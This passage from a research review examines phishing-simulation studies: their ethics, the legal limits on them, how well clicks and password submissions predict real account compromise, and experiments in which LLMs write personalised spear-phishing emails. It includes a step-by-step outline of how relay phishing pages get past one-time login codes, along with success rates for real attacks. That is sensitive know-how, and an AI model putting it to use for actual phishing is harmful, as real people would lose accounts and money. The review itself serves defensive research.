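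Trademark law can also limit which lures a study can use. Volkamer and colleagues say that an organisation avoids infringing another company's trademark when using its logo only if it runs the simulation internally, on its own systems, and the simulation has no business purpose of its own. This makes it harder to hire an outside company to run the simulation. If the imitated company refuses permission or the lawyers object, the study has to leave out some of the most common kinds of phishing.

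### From opens to payments

| Outcome | Example | Important conditions | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Tracking pixels in staff simulations | Staff have been told about tracking | European rules on information stored on devices |
| Click | Emails to university staff in Germany | Warning, debriefing and anonymous results | Data protection and staff councils |
| Reply | Answers sent through an auction site | Researchers never receive the password | Replies may contain confidential information |
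| Credential submission | Students' logins checked at Indiana | Passwords checked but not stored | Using the password would be unauthorised access |
| Payment | Donations from a bonus given by the researchers | Participants choose to give and know the purpose | Taking money by deception may be fraud |

Opening the email is the outcome furthest from harm, since the recipient only has to read it, but recording it may still require consent in the EU. Under the ePrivacy Directive, senders generally need consent to store or read information on someone's device. Guidance adopted by the European Data Protection Board in 2024 applies this to tracking pixels, which record opens, and to links that identify the recipient. It is less clear how the rule applies to an employer that sends test emails within its own network.

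Clicks carry little technical risk because researchers control the landing page. The remaining risks are embarrassment and trouble at work, which researchers can reduce by keeping participants' names from managers.

Email replies are harder to make safe than entries on a landing page. The page can discard what a person types before it leaves the browser, but a reply arrives complete and may contain a client's name or a confidential document. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking for something worthless outside the study, as Wright and Marett did when they asked students for a code created for the experiment. The auction-site experiment counted answers to a harmless question.

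Boards have more than once approved studies that measure password entry. Besides the Indiana experiment, a university board in Chicago approved the experiment with the fake email about a $15 gift card. The researchers debriefed the participants afterwards. Nothing in the Common Rule specifically prohibits storing passwords, but section 46.111 requires boards to make sure that a study does not expose people to unnecessary risk. Storing passwords is therefore hard to justify, because a page can record that someone entered a password and then discard it.

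The next step is entering the account, and careful study design does not remove the legal barrier to doing so. Indiana's login check confirmed that a password was valid without opening the account.

Payments raise legal and practical problems. US law on wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences over the internet. A promise to return the money would not undo an overdraft or a missed bill. Volkamer and colleagues add that a simulated payment request is easy to send, but that it is hard to check whether the recipient believed it. They also point out that anyone who complied with a request to switch off security software would put the organisation at risk.

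The donations and the harmless app described earlier avoid these problems because participants had agreed to take part and risked little. None of these studies took participants' own money by deception. An employer could in principle go further and authorise a test with its own money, for example by letting an accountant start a transfer between two company accounts and stopping it before completion. The law would be less of an obstacle because the money's owner has agreed, but the accountant would still need protection from blame.

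### Three ways to run a study

The first of three approaches is to recruit volunteers. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 participants through flyers around university campuses and messages to university email groups, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. The sign-up survey described the study in detail but told participants they would receive "targeted marketing emails", without mentioning phishing or that the researchers would record clicks. The researchers considered this deception necessary to avoid making people suspicious, and debriefed everyone afterwards.

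These participants consented to receive emails for a study, but not to the outcome it measured. In US terms, the researchers altered consent instead of waiving it. Anyone who did not want the emails could decline to sign up.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues studied 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its mandatory security training. Neither the university nor the researchers' own institute had an ethics board for such research. The data protection officers of both institutions approved the study, and the university's security officer and administration reviewed the design. The personnel council, an elected body that represents staff, had approved the phishing training and agreed that employees could not withdraw from it.

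The researchers did not ask individual employees for consent. They argued that the study added little risk because staff would have received generic phishing emails anyway. This is convincing for the generic emails but less so for the personalised ones. To write those, the researchers searched the web for information about employees and used AI to turn it into profiles, which the usual training did not involve. They reduced the risk by processing the profiles on their own servers, deleting them after the study and reading every email before sending it.

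At Indiana, the researchers gave participants no warning. According to the Indiana Daily Student's *Students go phishing for user info* (2005), the two graduate students who ran the experiment met the ethics board repeatedly during the semester and submitted two protocols. The first covered collecting information from public websites, and the board exempted it from oversight. The second covered sending the emails and went to the full committee, which waived consent on condition that all the targets were Indiana students. Afterwards, participants received an email explaining what had happened and inviting them to comment on a website.

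Participants' later reactions suggest that the exempt part of the study, the collection of public information, deserved more attention. Some thought the researchers had broken into their address books. Others knew the information came from social networking sites but still considered its use a violation of privacy. In Braunschweig, by contrast, the data protection officers had to approve the collection of public information as well as the rest of the study.

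The three studies gave people different chances to refuse. Volunteers could decline before the study began. Indiana students could ask to leave after they learned about it, and seven did. Employees in Braunschweig could do neither, although their elected council had agreed on their behalf. Such a council can protect employees from punishment and unfair treatment, but it cannot know which of them would object to researchers profiling them.

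### Harm to participants and staff

Of the 1,731 people in the Indiana experiment, 921 received phishing emails, and the researchers used the names and addresses of the other 810 as senders. The campus support centre received 30 complaints, or 1.7% of participants. More people were probably unhappy, because some may have complained only on the website or not at all.

The website received 440 posts in three days. Most supported the experiment, but the posts do not reliably measure participants' views, because they were anonymous and a popular technology site had sent outsiders there. Some critics called for the university to dismiss or expel the researchers, or for prosecutors to charge them. Nobody who posted admitted falling for the emails, although most of those who received one from a friend had entered a valid password. The researchers spent considerable effort removing abusive posts,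 then closed the discussion. The Indiana Daily Student's *Phishing experiment attracts national debate about ethics of study* (2005) reports that they did not have enough people to monitor it.

The experiment also affected people who had received no phishing email. Some of the apparent senders thought their computers had a virus after friends asked them about messages they had not sent. Some may have changed their passwords or installed antivirus software unnecessarily. The experiment took place near the end of the semester, when students were already under pressure. *Students make easy bait*, a 2005 Indiana Daily Student article, accepted that the research was important but warned that students would be less willing to support university research if it made them feel victimised.

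Volkamer and colleagues argue more broadly against testing staff in this way. Employees may feel that their organisation is attacking them, and those who fail may lose confidence in their ability to recognise phishing. They may also become too cautious, leaving invoices unpaid or customers unanswered. Some people click on every test email in protest.

The tests can also weaken security. If an organisation relaxes its email filters so that simulated messages get through, real phishing may get through too. Criminals can pose as the organisers and send employees a link to their "results". Someone who falls for a real attack may assume it was a test and not report it. Volkamer and colleagues say they have seen several organisations abandon or scale back simulations because the IT staff could not handle the questions and reports. They recommend better technical protection, a good reporting system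 and other ways of raising awareness.

They argue mainly from experience and earlier research, so their paper cannot show how often these problems occur. The large simulations described earlier give mixed evidence. Lain and colleagues' partner company sorted reports automatically, which kept its IT staff from being overwhelmed. But its training page led to more mistakes, which casts doubt on one of the main benefits of simulations. Reports of harmless emails apparently rose at the bank Doing and colleagues studied, as one would expect if simulations made people overcautious.

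Defenders of simulations can also count only submitted passwords as failures, as Schwartz's team at Yahoo does. This should reduce the pressure on employees to inspect every message, but they may still resent the deception.

Czybik and colleagues justify this kind of research on different grounds, arguing that organisations need to know how well personalised attacks work before they can prepare for them. The research can provide this benefit even if the test teaches participants nothing, but the benefit depends on accurate measurement. Some of the steps that protect participants make the measurement less accurate.

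### How advance warning affects the results

University employees in Braunschweig received an email about the phishing training a week before the first test messages. It linked to advice on recognising phishing but did not say when the test would begin. The university's administration and personnel council required this warning, and Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that it introduced bias.

They cite Baillon and colleagues' experiment at a Dutch ministry to argue that more people in Braunschweig would have clicked without the warning. In that experiment, emails explaining phishing reduced clicks by about a fifth. If the Braunschweig warning reduced clicks by the same proportion, a measured click rate of 10% would correspond to nearly 13% without it. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because the ministry's emails had different contents and its employees had different training.

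The argument that a warning makes the measured click rate a lower bound does not apply to the ratio of click rates between two kinds of lure. Suppose that, without a warning, 8% of people click on a generic email and 16% on a personalised one. After a warning, they notice typical signs of phishing, which are more common in the generic email, so the warning prevents half the clicks on the generic email but only a quarter of those on the personalised one. The click rates fall to 4% and 12%, and the ratio rises from 2 to 3.

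| | Generic email | Personalised email | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8% | 16% | 2 | 8 points |
| Warning | 4% | 12% | 3 | 8 points |

Both click rates are lower, but the advantage of personalisation looks greater as a ratio. That ratio would be right for an organisation that regularly warns its staff but too high for one that does not. If the staff council agreed, researchers could measure how much warnings affect the ratio by randomly giving some participants an earlier or more detailed warning.

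The instructions in Braunschweig told employees to delete suspicious emails and not to click on links, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. This may have reduced clicks by people who were only curious about the test. A low reporting rate would also have revealed little, because employees who deleted the email without reporting it had followed the instructions.

### How volunteers differ from ordinary recipients

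Volunteers who expect marketing emails may treat an unfamiliar message differently from people who expect nothing. Some will be more suspicious of messages from strangers, while others may click because they think reading the emails is part of the study. Heiding and colleagues' participants had also agreed to take part in university research, and one of the phishing emails offered a chance to collaborate on research. That offer may have interested them more than it would have interested the average student or employee.

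Signing up also made the emails easier to personalise. Participants gave their university and field of work, which helped the AI tool find the right person even when many people shared a name. A real attacker might have this information but would often have to find it first.

Randomly assigning volunteers to emails prevents these influences from favouring one arm because of who was in it. It does not make their click rates representative, and the comparison may not apply elsewhere if volunteers respond unusually well to one type of email. A longer study, as CAIDA suggests, could help, because participants who agree to receive unspecified emails at some point during a year will probably think less about being tested than if they expect a test within days.

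### How privacy rules and vetting affect the lures

Czybik and colleagues removed only four emails for inappropriate content, so their manual review probably had little effect on the overall click rate. The privacy requirements had more effect, because they were part of the reason the researchers ran AI models on their own computers instead of using more capable commercial services. The researchers also wanted to imitate an attacker trying to remain undetected. In a small trial with people who had consented, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, so the safeguards probably made the AI-written emails less effective than those a less scrupulous attacker could send.

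Vetting could have the opposite effect if it removes mistakes. An AI system may confuse two people with the same name or write an absurd message, and an attacker who sends thousands of emails will not check them all. If reviewers discard every such email, the study measures AI with human quality control. Researchers can show the effect by reporting how many emails they changed or removed in each arm, and by counting those recipients as not having clicked.

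### How telling people at the click affects the results

In Braunschweig, anyone who clicked immediately saw a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise. This spares people hours of worry and offers advice when it may be most relevant. But it also ends the experiment at the click, so the researchers cannot know who would have entered a password.

Disclosing the test to people who click can also influence people who have not clicked. The Braunschweig emails went out over two weeks, so an employee who clicked on the first day could tell colleagues that the test had begun. A warning about a generic email is more useful to them because they will receive the same text, while a personalised email may look different in each inbox. Disclosure could therefore reduce clicks on generic emails more and exaggerate the advantage of personalisation. Real victims also warn one another,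 but usually less quickly, because they see no web page explaining their mistake. Sending both kinds of email at the same time would leave less opportunity for early warnings. At Indiana, all the messages arrived within three minutes.

The alternatives require more deception. Volkamer and colleagues describe simulations that show a false message about a technical problem or send the person to a legitimate website, and reveal the truth later or never. The Indiana study used a false server message in this way, which left participants deceived for longer. A less drastic option is to explain the test once people submit the form, on a page that doesn't capture what they type. Researchers would tell people who click but don't submit when the study ends. They could then record both clicks and submissions without prolonging the deception of those most likely to worry about their passwords.

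## How well does each outcome predict real compromise?

Phishing studies have to stop before anyone loses an account or money, so their usefulness depends on how well the outcome they record predicts compromise. This can vary with the purpose of the prediction. A company deciding which employees need extra protection wants to predict which people attackers will compromise. Someone comparing two lures wants to know which message would lead to more compromises, and an insurer wants to know which organisations are most at risk.

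If the employees who click most often in simulations also lose their accounts most often, clicks would help a company find vulnerable people. Clicks may still be a poor way to compare lures or organisations, because the lure with the most clicks might obtain few passwords, and the organisation with the most clicks might have login security that makes a stolen password useless.

### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

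Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about is rare or takes years to appear. They often measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, but surrogates can be badly misleading. Heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave some of them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs suppressed the beats, but in a large randomised trial more patients died on two of them than on a placebo.

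A surrogate therefore has to correlate with the true outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate also has to predict its effect on the true outcome. In the strictest version of this test, the surrogate has to capture the whole effect, so that once researchers know a patient's surrogate outcome, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help them predict the risk of death.

In a phishing study, the treatment may be a training course, a warning label or a different lure. Clicks pass the strict test only if *q*, the probability that a click ends in compromise, is the same in every arm. In the invented example below, clicks fail this test even though they correlate with compromise.

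| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Click | 100 | 70 |
| Submit a password | 40 | 40 |
| Lose their account | 20 | 20 |

Suppose 100 people click a phishing link, and everyone who loses an account is among them. Clicking is then a good sign of who is at risk. If training reduces clicks by 30%, but the 30 people it stops would all have left at the login form, it prevents no compromises. Security keys could have the opposite effect, preventing compromises without changing the number of clicks.

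The size of an effect can change even between neighbouring steps. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, training increased dangerous actions more than it increased clicks. The experiment could not show whether training would have increased compromise even more.

Medical researchers can check a surrogate outcome by collecting many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome it stands in for, then seeing whether treatments with larger effects on one also had larger effects on the other. To do the same, phishing researchers would need experiments that also recorded real compromises. Measurements of real attacks are a partial substitute because they can show how often one step leads to another, but nobody randomly assigned the victims to different lures.

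### How many visitors submit the form

In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014) studied attacks on Google users between 2011 and 2014. They examined the server logs of 100 phishing pages that criminals had built with Google Forms and that Google later took down. Submissions averaged 13.7% of page views, ranging from 3% on the least successful page to 45% on the most successful.

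The pages with low rates were poorly made and contained little more than boxes for a username and password. The researchers assumed that people who submitted the form had entered accurate credentials, and they warned that pages on Google Forms may not be typical of phishing pages.

*Phishing Success Rates and Google Phish* (2014), a blog post published the week after the researchers presented the study, says the press widely misinterpreted the study. The 13.7% covers only people who had already reached a phishing page, so it is far higher than the share of recipients who would give away a password. It is also a rate per page view, not per person. If every visitor loaded the form twice before deciding, 13.7% per view would mean that 27% of visitors submitted it.

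*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites another measurement, from an experiment that counted individuals. Researchers let criminals install phishing kits, or ready-made fake websites, on a decoy server, which replaced whatever victims typed with false data before the criminals could collect it. After removing visits by the criminals, search engines and security researchers, the experimenters counted 2,468 victims who reached a page, of whom 215 (9%) submitted data.

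Both rates are much lower than in simulations, where between 37% and 97% of people who clicked also submitted the form. Many real phishing pages are crude, whereas organisations often write simulated emails for their own staff and exempt those emails from filters. A typical simulation may therefore exaggerate how many passwords an average criminal would obtain per click. It may be more realistic for a skilled attacker, since the best page in Bursztein and colleagues' sample had a higher submission rate than some simulations.

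### How many visitors later suffer fraud

Oest and colleagues tracked phishing victims through to fraudulent transactions on their accounts, which no simulation can do. They worked with a major financial company that criminals often imitate. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the website they copy, and some send victims to the real site after taking their details. Either way, the victim's browser contacts the company, which can sometimes recognise the customer from an earlier visit.

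The researchers used these contacts to identify customers who had visited phishing pages between October 2018 and September 2019. The company then found that 7.42% of these customers' accounts later had a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after the visit. The earliest fraud occurred within an hour.

This comes close to measuring *q* in the field, since it covers every step from reaching the page to the attacker's gain. But some customers might have suffered fraud anyway, for example because criminals had obtained their passwords from another company. If 0.5% of similar customers who had not visited a phishing page suffered fraud in the same period, the visits would account for about 6.9 of the 7.42 percentage points. Oest and colleagues do not give a figure for a comparison group.

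They call 7.42% a lower bound on phishing's success because their method cannot identify fraud against visitors whom the company did not recognise. Those missing cases make the total number of victims a lower bound, but not the rate, because the unrecognised visitors are missing from the denominator too. Better reasons to think the rate is too low are that the company saw fraud only on its own accounts, not identity theft or losses elsewhere, and that during the study it secured the accounts of many people who had visited phishing pages.

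The figure also applies only to customers of the company. A criminal who imitates a bank in a mass mailing will get clicks from people who have no account there. If one in four people who clicked were customers, the corresponding rate among everyone who clicked would be about 1.9%. An employer that imitates its own login page does not have this problem because all its employees have accounts.

Rates from different field studies can't validly be combined to estimate how many password submissions end in fraud, because the studies covered different attacks. For example, if 9% of visitors submit a password and 7.42% suffer fraud, dividing the second rate by the first would imply that more than four in five submissions end in fraud. Using Bursztein and colleagues' 13.7% as the submission rate would lower the share to about 54%, but that rate is based on page views rather than visitors.

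### Which visits are most dangerous

In Oest and colleagues' data, the average victim loaded 2.43 pages of a phishing website, enough to open the site and submit credentials. Victims who loaded more pages than average and also returned to the company's real website were about 10 times more likely to suffer a fraudulent withdrawal later. The researchers think these victims had filled in several forms, giving the criminals more personal information.

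This is evidence that later steps predict harm better than the initial click. But the researchers inferred what people had submitted from which pages those people loaded. Attackers might also have preferred to withdraw money from accounts with larger balances, whatever the account holders did on the phishing site.

The risk from a click also depends on when it happens. Oest and colleagues found that the phishing sites they studied were online for about nine hours on average before security organisations detected them. Browsers then began to warn people. They estimate that the attacks were about 72% as effective within an hour of detection as they had been before, and about 44% as effective by the end of the second hour. A person who clicks late may therefore see a warning instead of the fake login page. If an organisation has exempted its simulated phishing pages from such warnings, a late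 click in the simulation counts as much as an early one.

### From a stolen password to a stolen account

Bursztein and colleagues entered the details of 200 decoy Google accounts into 200 phishing pages to find out how quickly criminals use stolen passwords. Criminals tried to access 20% of the accounts within 30 minutes and 50% within seven hours. Some accounts attracted no attempt, possibly because the phishing page or the mailbox collecting the passwords had already shut down.

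A submission therefore carries a substantial risk of compromise but does not guarantee it. At that speed, a report delayed by a few minutes will often still be in time to prevent harm, but one made the next morning may be too late.

Li, Ranieri and colleagues (2017), in *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?*, studied passwords that criminals had stolen between March 2016 and March 2017. They identified 12.4 million potential victims of phishing kits, 788,000 potential victims of software that records what people type, and 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from data breaches. They checked whether the passwords opened the victims' Google accounts.

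The share of stolen passwords that opened the victim's Google account ranged from 7% for data breaches to 25% for phishing. The share of phished passwords that were genuine could have been higher than 25%, because many of the phishing kits imitated other services. A victim could have given away a real Dropbox password that did not open their Google account. Some entries were false, since 5% of the Gmail addresses typed into phishing pages did not exist. The share of false entries could also be higher than 5%, because people can enter a real address with an invented password.

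Google users whose valid password had been captured by a phishing kit had 463 times the odds of being hijacked that a random user had. The odds were only about 12 times a random user's when the valid password had been exposed in a data breach. One reason for the difference is that phishing kits also collect details such as the victim's location and browser, which can help a criminal imitate the victim's normal login.

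The probability that a phished account will be hijacked depends on the base rate as well as the odds ratio. If criminals hijack 1 in 10,000 random accounts, an odds ratio of 463 implies a risk of about 4% for phished accounts, but if they hijack 1 in 1,000, the risk is about 32%. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of losing the password, since people who fall for phishing may take more risks in other ways. Still, the ratio is so large that a valid phished password is a much stronger warning sign than a click.

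### After the attacker logs in

Criminals do not exploit every account they enter. Bursztein and colleagues found that hijackers spent about three minutes assessing an account, often by searching the victim's email for terms such as "wire transfer" and "bank". They abandoned accounts that did not seem valuable enough and spent another 15 to 20 minutes looking for ways to make money from the rest.

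The losses may also fall on other people. Hijackers often posed as the victim and asked contacts for an emergency loan, or sent them phishing emails. Over the next 60 days, the victims' contacts lost accounts to hijackers 36 times as often as a random group of active users. The first hijacking may not explain all of this difference, since friends and colleagues often share an email provider or employer that criminals are already targeting. But if it explains even part, counting one compromise per stolen password misses some of the harm.

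### Login challenges and multi-factor authentication

A password alone may not be enough to get into an account. Google and many other services assess the risk of each login, for example by checking whether it comes from a familiar device or location. If a login looks suspicious, the service may block it or ask for further proof of identity. Multi-factor authentication routinely requires a second proof, such as a code sent to the user's phone or a physical security key.

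These checks stop an attacker who has only a password, but codes do not stop an attacker who relays the login as it happens:

1. The victim opens a page that looks like the real site but runs on the attacker's server.
2. The victim types a password, which the server immediately passes to the real site.
3. The real site asks for a code, and the attacker's page shows the same request.
4. The victim enters the code, and the server passes it on before it expires.
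5. The real site accepts the login and issues a session cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in.
6. The attacker copies the cookie and uses the account without needing the password or another code.

Two of the large attacks that Oest and colleagues examined used relays. The researchers say such relays can defeat most forms of two-factor authentication, and that stopping them may require security keys, which do not complete a login at the attacker's address.

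Relays have since become a standard commercial product. According to Flare's *The Phishing Kits Economy in Cybercrime Markets*, kits that capture session cookies and get past one-time codes now dominate the market. Flare is a security vendor, and the popularity of these kits does not show how often they succeed. Still, their popularity means researchers cannot assume that a submitted password is harmless just because the account also requires a code.

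Suppose 100 employees submit a password to a fake page. Of these, 10 need only the password to log in, 60 also need a code, and 30 also need a security key. If the page only stores passwords, the attacker gets into 10 accounts. If it relays the login and 48 of the 60 people also enter their code, the attacker gets into 58. A simulation that ends with the password form would record 100 submissions in both cases.

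The number of submissions could still be a good way to compare two lures sent to the same employees, if a submission is equally likely to lead to access with either lure. Random assignment helps by giving both groups a similar mix of login methods. But the people who submit their credentials may still differ between the groups, and one lure may prepare them better for a request for a login code. For example, a request for a code seems more natural after an email about a new security check than after one about a parcel.

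Comparisons over time are less reliable. If an organisation gives everyone security keys between two simulations and the submission rate stays at 4%, that rate represents a much smaller risk in the second. To compare the two, the organisation would need to record which login methods protected the accounts of the people who submitted credentials.

### Do clicks identify the people at risk?

At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees who clicked on one simulated phish were roughly twice as likely to click on the next as those who had not (20.04% versus 9.25%).

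A click on one phishing email is of limited use for predicting who will click on the next. At this university's average click rate of 12.47%, about 1,250 of 10,000 employees would click on a first email. Around 250 of them would click on a second, along with 810 of the people who ignored the first. More than three quarters of the clicks on the second email would therefore come from people who did not click on the first.

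Some employees may click repeatedly because they are always more likely to click, or because clicking once and seeing the training page changes what they do next. Hydari and colleagues tried to separate these explanations statistically. Before any adjustment for differences between employees, a previous click was associated with an increase of 11.6 percentage points in the probability of clicking again. They estimate that its causal effect is between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

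They conclude that stable differences may explain roughly 85–90% of the apparent persistence, but this calculation uses the 1.4-point estimate. If the true effect is 7.1 points, their adjustments remove only about 39% of the original 11.6 points. Stable differences probably matter a great deal, but they could explain anywhere from less than half of the pattern to almost all of it.

The cause of repeated clicking matters less for predicting who will click than for deciding what to do about it. A stable habit is at least as useful a predictor as a temporary one. But if people click repeatedly because of their job or habits, preventing one click will do little to prevent later ones, and their organisation may need to give them better technical protection.

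A click also predicts behaviour better when the next email is similar. Hydari and colleagues compared the cues in consecutive emails, such as urgency, authority and appeals to curiosity. In their main model, a previous click raised the probability of clicking again by 4.1 percentage points if the two emails had no cues in common and by 11.1 points if the cues were identical. Clicks on a simulated parcel notice may therefore be poor predictors of who would fall for a fake message from the finance director.

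### From simulated clicks to real incidents

Hydari and colleagues predicted another click on a simulated phishing email rather than a real compromise. The large datasets from Lain and colleagues and from Braun and colleagues also consist of responses to simulated emails. These results cannot show whether the people who failed the tests later lost their accounts to criminals.

Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, compared performance on a test of phishing detection with security problems on participants' own computers. Performance was unrelated to the presence of malicious software, files or web addresses. This is a reason not to assume that a test score predicts real harm, but it is weaker evidence about simulated phishing, because participants were judging emails in an experimental task, not receiving them unexpectedly at work. Malicious files are also a poor measure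 of password theft, which may leave no trace on the victim's computer, and people can get malicious software without falling for phishing.

Studies linking simulations to real incidents need many people because account hijacking is rare. Bursztein and colleagues observed about nine manual hijackings per million active Google users per day in 2012 and 2013. At that rate, an organisation with 1,000 employees would have about three a year, too few to tell whether people who click in simulations are at greater risk.

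Hydari and colleagues' data covered 19,341 university employees, who would suffer about 64 hijackings a year at the same rate. If 12.47% of employees had clicked on one simulated phish and clicking had no connection with hijacking, about 8 of the 64 victims would be people who had clicked. If clicking doubled the risk, about 14 would be. A large university might just be able to detect this difference in a year, but would need several years of data to measure the size of the effect well. Today's rate for workplace accounts could be very different from the rate for Google accounts more than a decade ago.

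A study of this kind would also have to record attacks that employees never noticed and allow for differences in exposure. Someone in accounts may receive more real phishing than a laboratory technician, and could suffer more compromises even if both are equally careful. If everyone who fails a simulation is then given extra protection that works, they may suffer few real compromises, and the simulation will look like a poor predictor even though it correctly identified who was vulnerable.

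*Beyond Detection*, a paper from the SANS Technology Institute, proposes using real phishing data to judge whether training works. Real attacks lack the artificial features of simulations, but employees do not all receive the same ones. An apparent improvement after training could mean only that attackers sent emails that were easier to spot.

### Comparing messages and organisations

In Bursztein and colleagues' sample of real attacks, 1,000 views of the least effective page would have produced about 30 submissions, and 1,000 views of the most effective about 450. Two emails that lead to pages this different could get the same number of clicks but differ fifteenfold in the number of passwords they obtain, which is a clear reason not to rank messages by clicks alone. The gap will be smaller in an experiment that sends everyone to the same page.

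The largest 10% of attacks in Oest and colleagues' data accounted for 89% of the victims. Results for an average phishing email may therefore be a poor guide to the most harmful campaigns, some of which stayed online for months by evading detection.

Comparing organisations is harder still because their technical defences differ. In Bursztein and colleagues' sample, more than 99% of the email addresses that victims entered ended in .edu, which is used mainly by American universities. The researchers suggest that universities running their own email had weaker spam filters than large providers. They cite earlier work in which basic commercial filters let through about 10 times as much spam as those of a provider such as Gmail. If this explanation is right, filtering affected who became a victim more than any plausible difference in how carefully people read their email.

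The number of employees also affects what a click rate means. Suppose an attacker emails 500 people, 6% of them click and 7% of clicks lead to a compromise. The chance of at least one compromise is then about 88%, if the outcomes are independent. Halving the click rate to 3% reduces it to 65%. If the attacker emails 5,000 people, the chance is above 99.9% at either click rate. Halving the click rate would still halve the expected number of compromised accounts, but that would hardly help if a single compromised account could seriously damage the organisation.

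The table rates how well each outcome predicts compromise, given this evidence. The ratings for opens, replies and reports are based mainly on how attacks work, because the field studies did not track whether compromise followed those responses.

| Outcome | Evidence | Strength of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Shows at most that someone displayed the message | Very weak |
| Click | 7.42% of recognised visitors to phishing pages later suffered fraud | Weak to moderate for people; weak for messages and organisations |
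| Repeated clicks | People who clicked once were about twice as likely to click on the next simulation | Moderate for another simulated click; unknown for real compromise |
| Reply | Lets the conversation continue, but the victim may still refuse | Weak, unless the reply contains the requested secret |
| Password submission | Criminals tried half of the decoy accounts within seven hours | Strong if a password is enough to log in; weak if the account requires a security key |
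| Valid password | Odds of hijacking 463 times those of a random Google user | Strong, but dependent on login checks |
| Report | Can lead the security team to block an attack | Weak for who is compromised; useful for how far an attack spreads |

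## What have studies of AI-written phishing measured?

In most studies of AI-written phishing, the last outcome measured is the click, and no study has measured whether recipients' accounts were compromised. A few studies recorded whether people typed something into a form after clicking, while others measured only people's opinions of an email.

The result also depends heavily on whether researchers compared the AI-written emails with ordinary spam or with an email written by a human expert. An AI-written email about the recipient's own work may get more clicks than spam because it is personal, not because an AI wrote it.

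### Ratings and stated intentions

Some studies of AI-written phishing did not send the emails to targets. According to Czybik and colleagues, Hazell generated personalised emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament in 2023 but sent none of them. Qi and colleagues paired a model that wrote phishing emails with one that criticised them, then judged the results with automated filters and human raters. Such studies can show that the emails are cheap to produce and read well, but not that anyone would act on them.

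Surveys come a little closer by asking people how they would respond. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-generated phishing emails to 180 working adults in the United States, who knew what the survey was about. The emails contained different amounts of detail about the participant's workplace. Participants gave 1,436 valid evaluations, or about eight each.

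The odds that a participant said they would click rose by 28% with each additional level of personalisation. If 20% of people said they would click at one level, about 24% would say so at the next. Convincingness also rose, by 2.4 points per level in one analysis. Emails from a named person who mentioned one of the participant's coworkers did better than emails from a department, although the researchers made this comparison only after the main analysis.

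Personalisation also made people who did not intend to click less likely to say they would report the email and more likely to say they would delete it. If people behave this way at work, personalised phishing gives an organisation fewer warnings as well as more clicks.

An AI wrote all the emails in Francia and colleagues' study, so the results concern personalisation, not the difference between AI and human authors. A student thesis, *The effect of different spear phishing e-mails on consumer vulnerability*, compares the two in an online experiment. Participants saw either AI-written or human-written spear phishing and answered as if they were the recipient, and their answers showed no significant difference in vulnerability. The two kinds of email may have been about equally persuasive, or the experiment may have been too small or too artificial to reveal a difference.

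People in a survey read an email because they are asked to. At work they might never open it, or they might click while distracted, and stated intentions don't account for either possibility.

### Clicks by volunteers

Heiding and colleagues counted clicks by the 101 volunteers they had recruited at universities. They randomly assigned each person to one of four arms:

- The control group received a message adapted from ordinary spam.
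- The expert group received an email that the researchers had written themselves, following guides to persuasion. Apart from the recipient's name, everyone in this group got the same text.
- The AI group received individual emails. GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write the email.
- The fourth group received emails produced in the same way, but two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text.

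| Arm | Clicks | Click rate per recipient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed on par with human experts. The two click rates are almost identical, but the ratio between them has a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.7. In an experiment of this size, the result is consistent with the AI emails being anywhere from about 40% less effective to 70% more effective than the expert email.

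The human help made little difference to the emails. The researchers changed the text of 48% of them, usually by only a word or two, and corrected the profile for 8%. In the two AI arms combined, 28 of 51 people clicked (55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 68%).

A formatting mistake makes the expert arm harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link covered 25 more words than the researchers intended. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked (73%), compared with 5 of the 13 who received the correct version (38%). The mistake may have drawn attention to the link or made it easier to click, but the difference could also be due to chance (exact test, *p* = 0.12).

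Excluding the 11 faulty emails raises the ratio of AI to expert clicks from 1.0, or equal performance, to 1.4 (interval 0.6 to 3.0), an apparent AI advantage of 40%. Neither ratio is precise enough to show whether the AI or expert emails performed better.

Even with perfect formatting, the experiment would not isolate the effect of AI authorship, because the AI wrote about each person's own projects and interests, while the expert email made a broad offer that could suit any researcher. An expert who had spent half an hour on each recipient might have done better. Heiding and colleagues chose a shared email partly because it suited a small group of similar people, and they expect it to work less well with a more varied audience.

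The control email was also unusual because it had been chosen and edited to get past spam filters. The researchers did not exempt their messages from filtering, and when filters blocked several candidates for the control email during testing, the researchers dropped those candidates and toned down the wording until an email got through. No filter blocked an AI-written email. Filters would often block real spam, so an attacker's gain from switching to AI could be larger than the click rates suggest. However, security software may have inflated those rates by following some of the links, and one false click adds about 4 percentage points to the click rate of an arm with 26 people.

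The same group had run a similar experiment with 112 participants a year earlier. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), the click rate was 30–44% for emails written by GPT-4, 69–79% for emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of guidelines for making phishing credible and relevant, and 19–28% for the control group. AI-written emails were about 0.4 to 0.6 times as effective as human-written ones in this experiment and equally effective in the later one.

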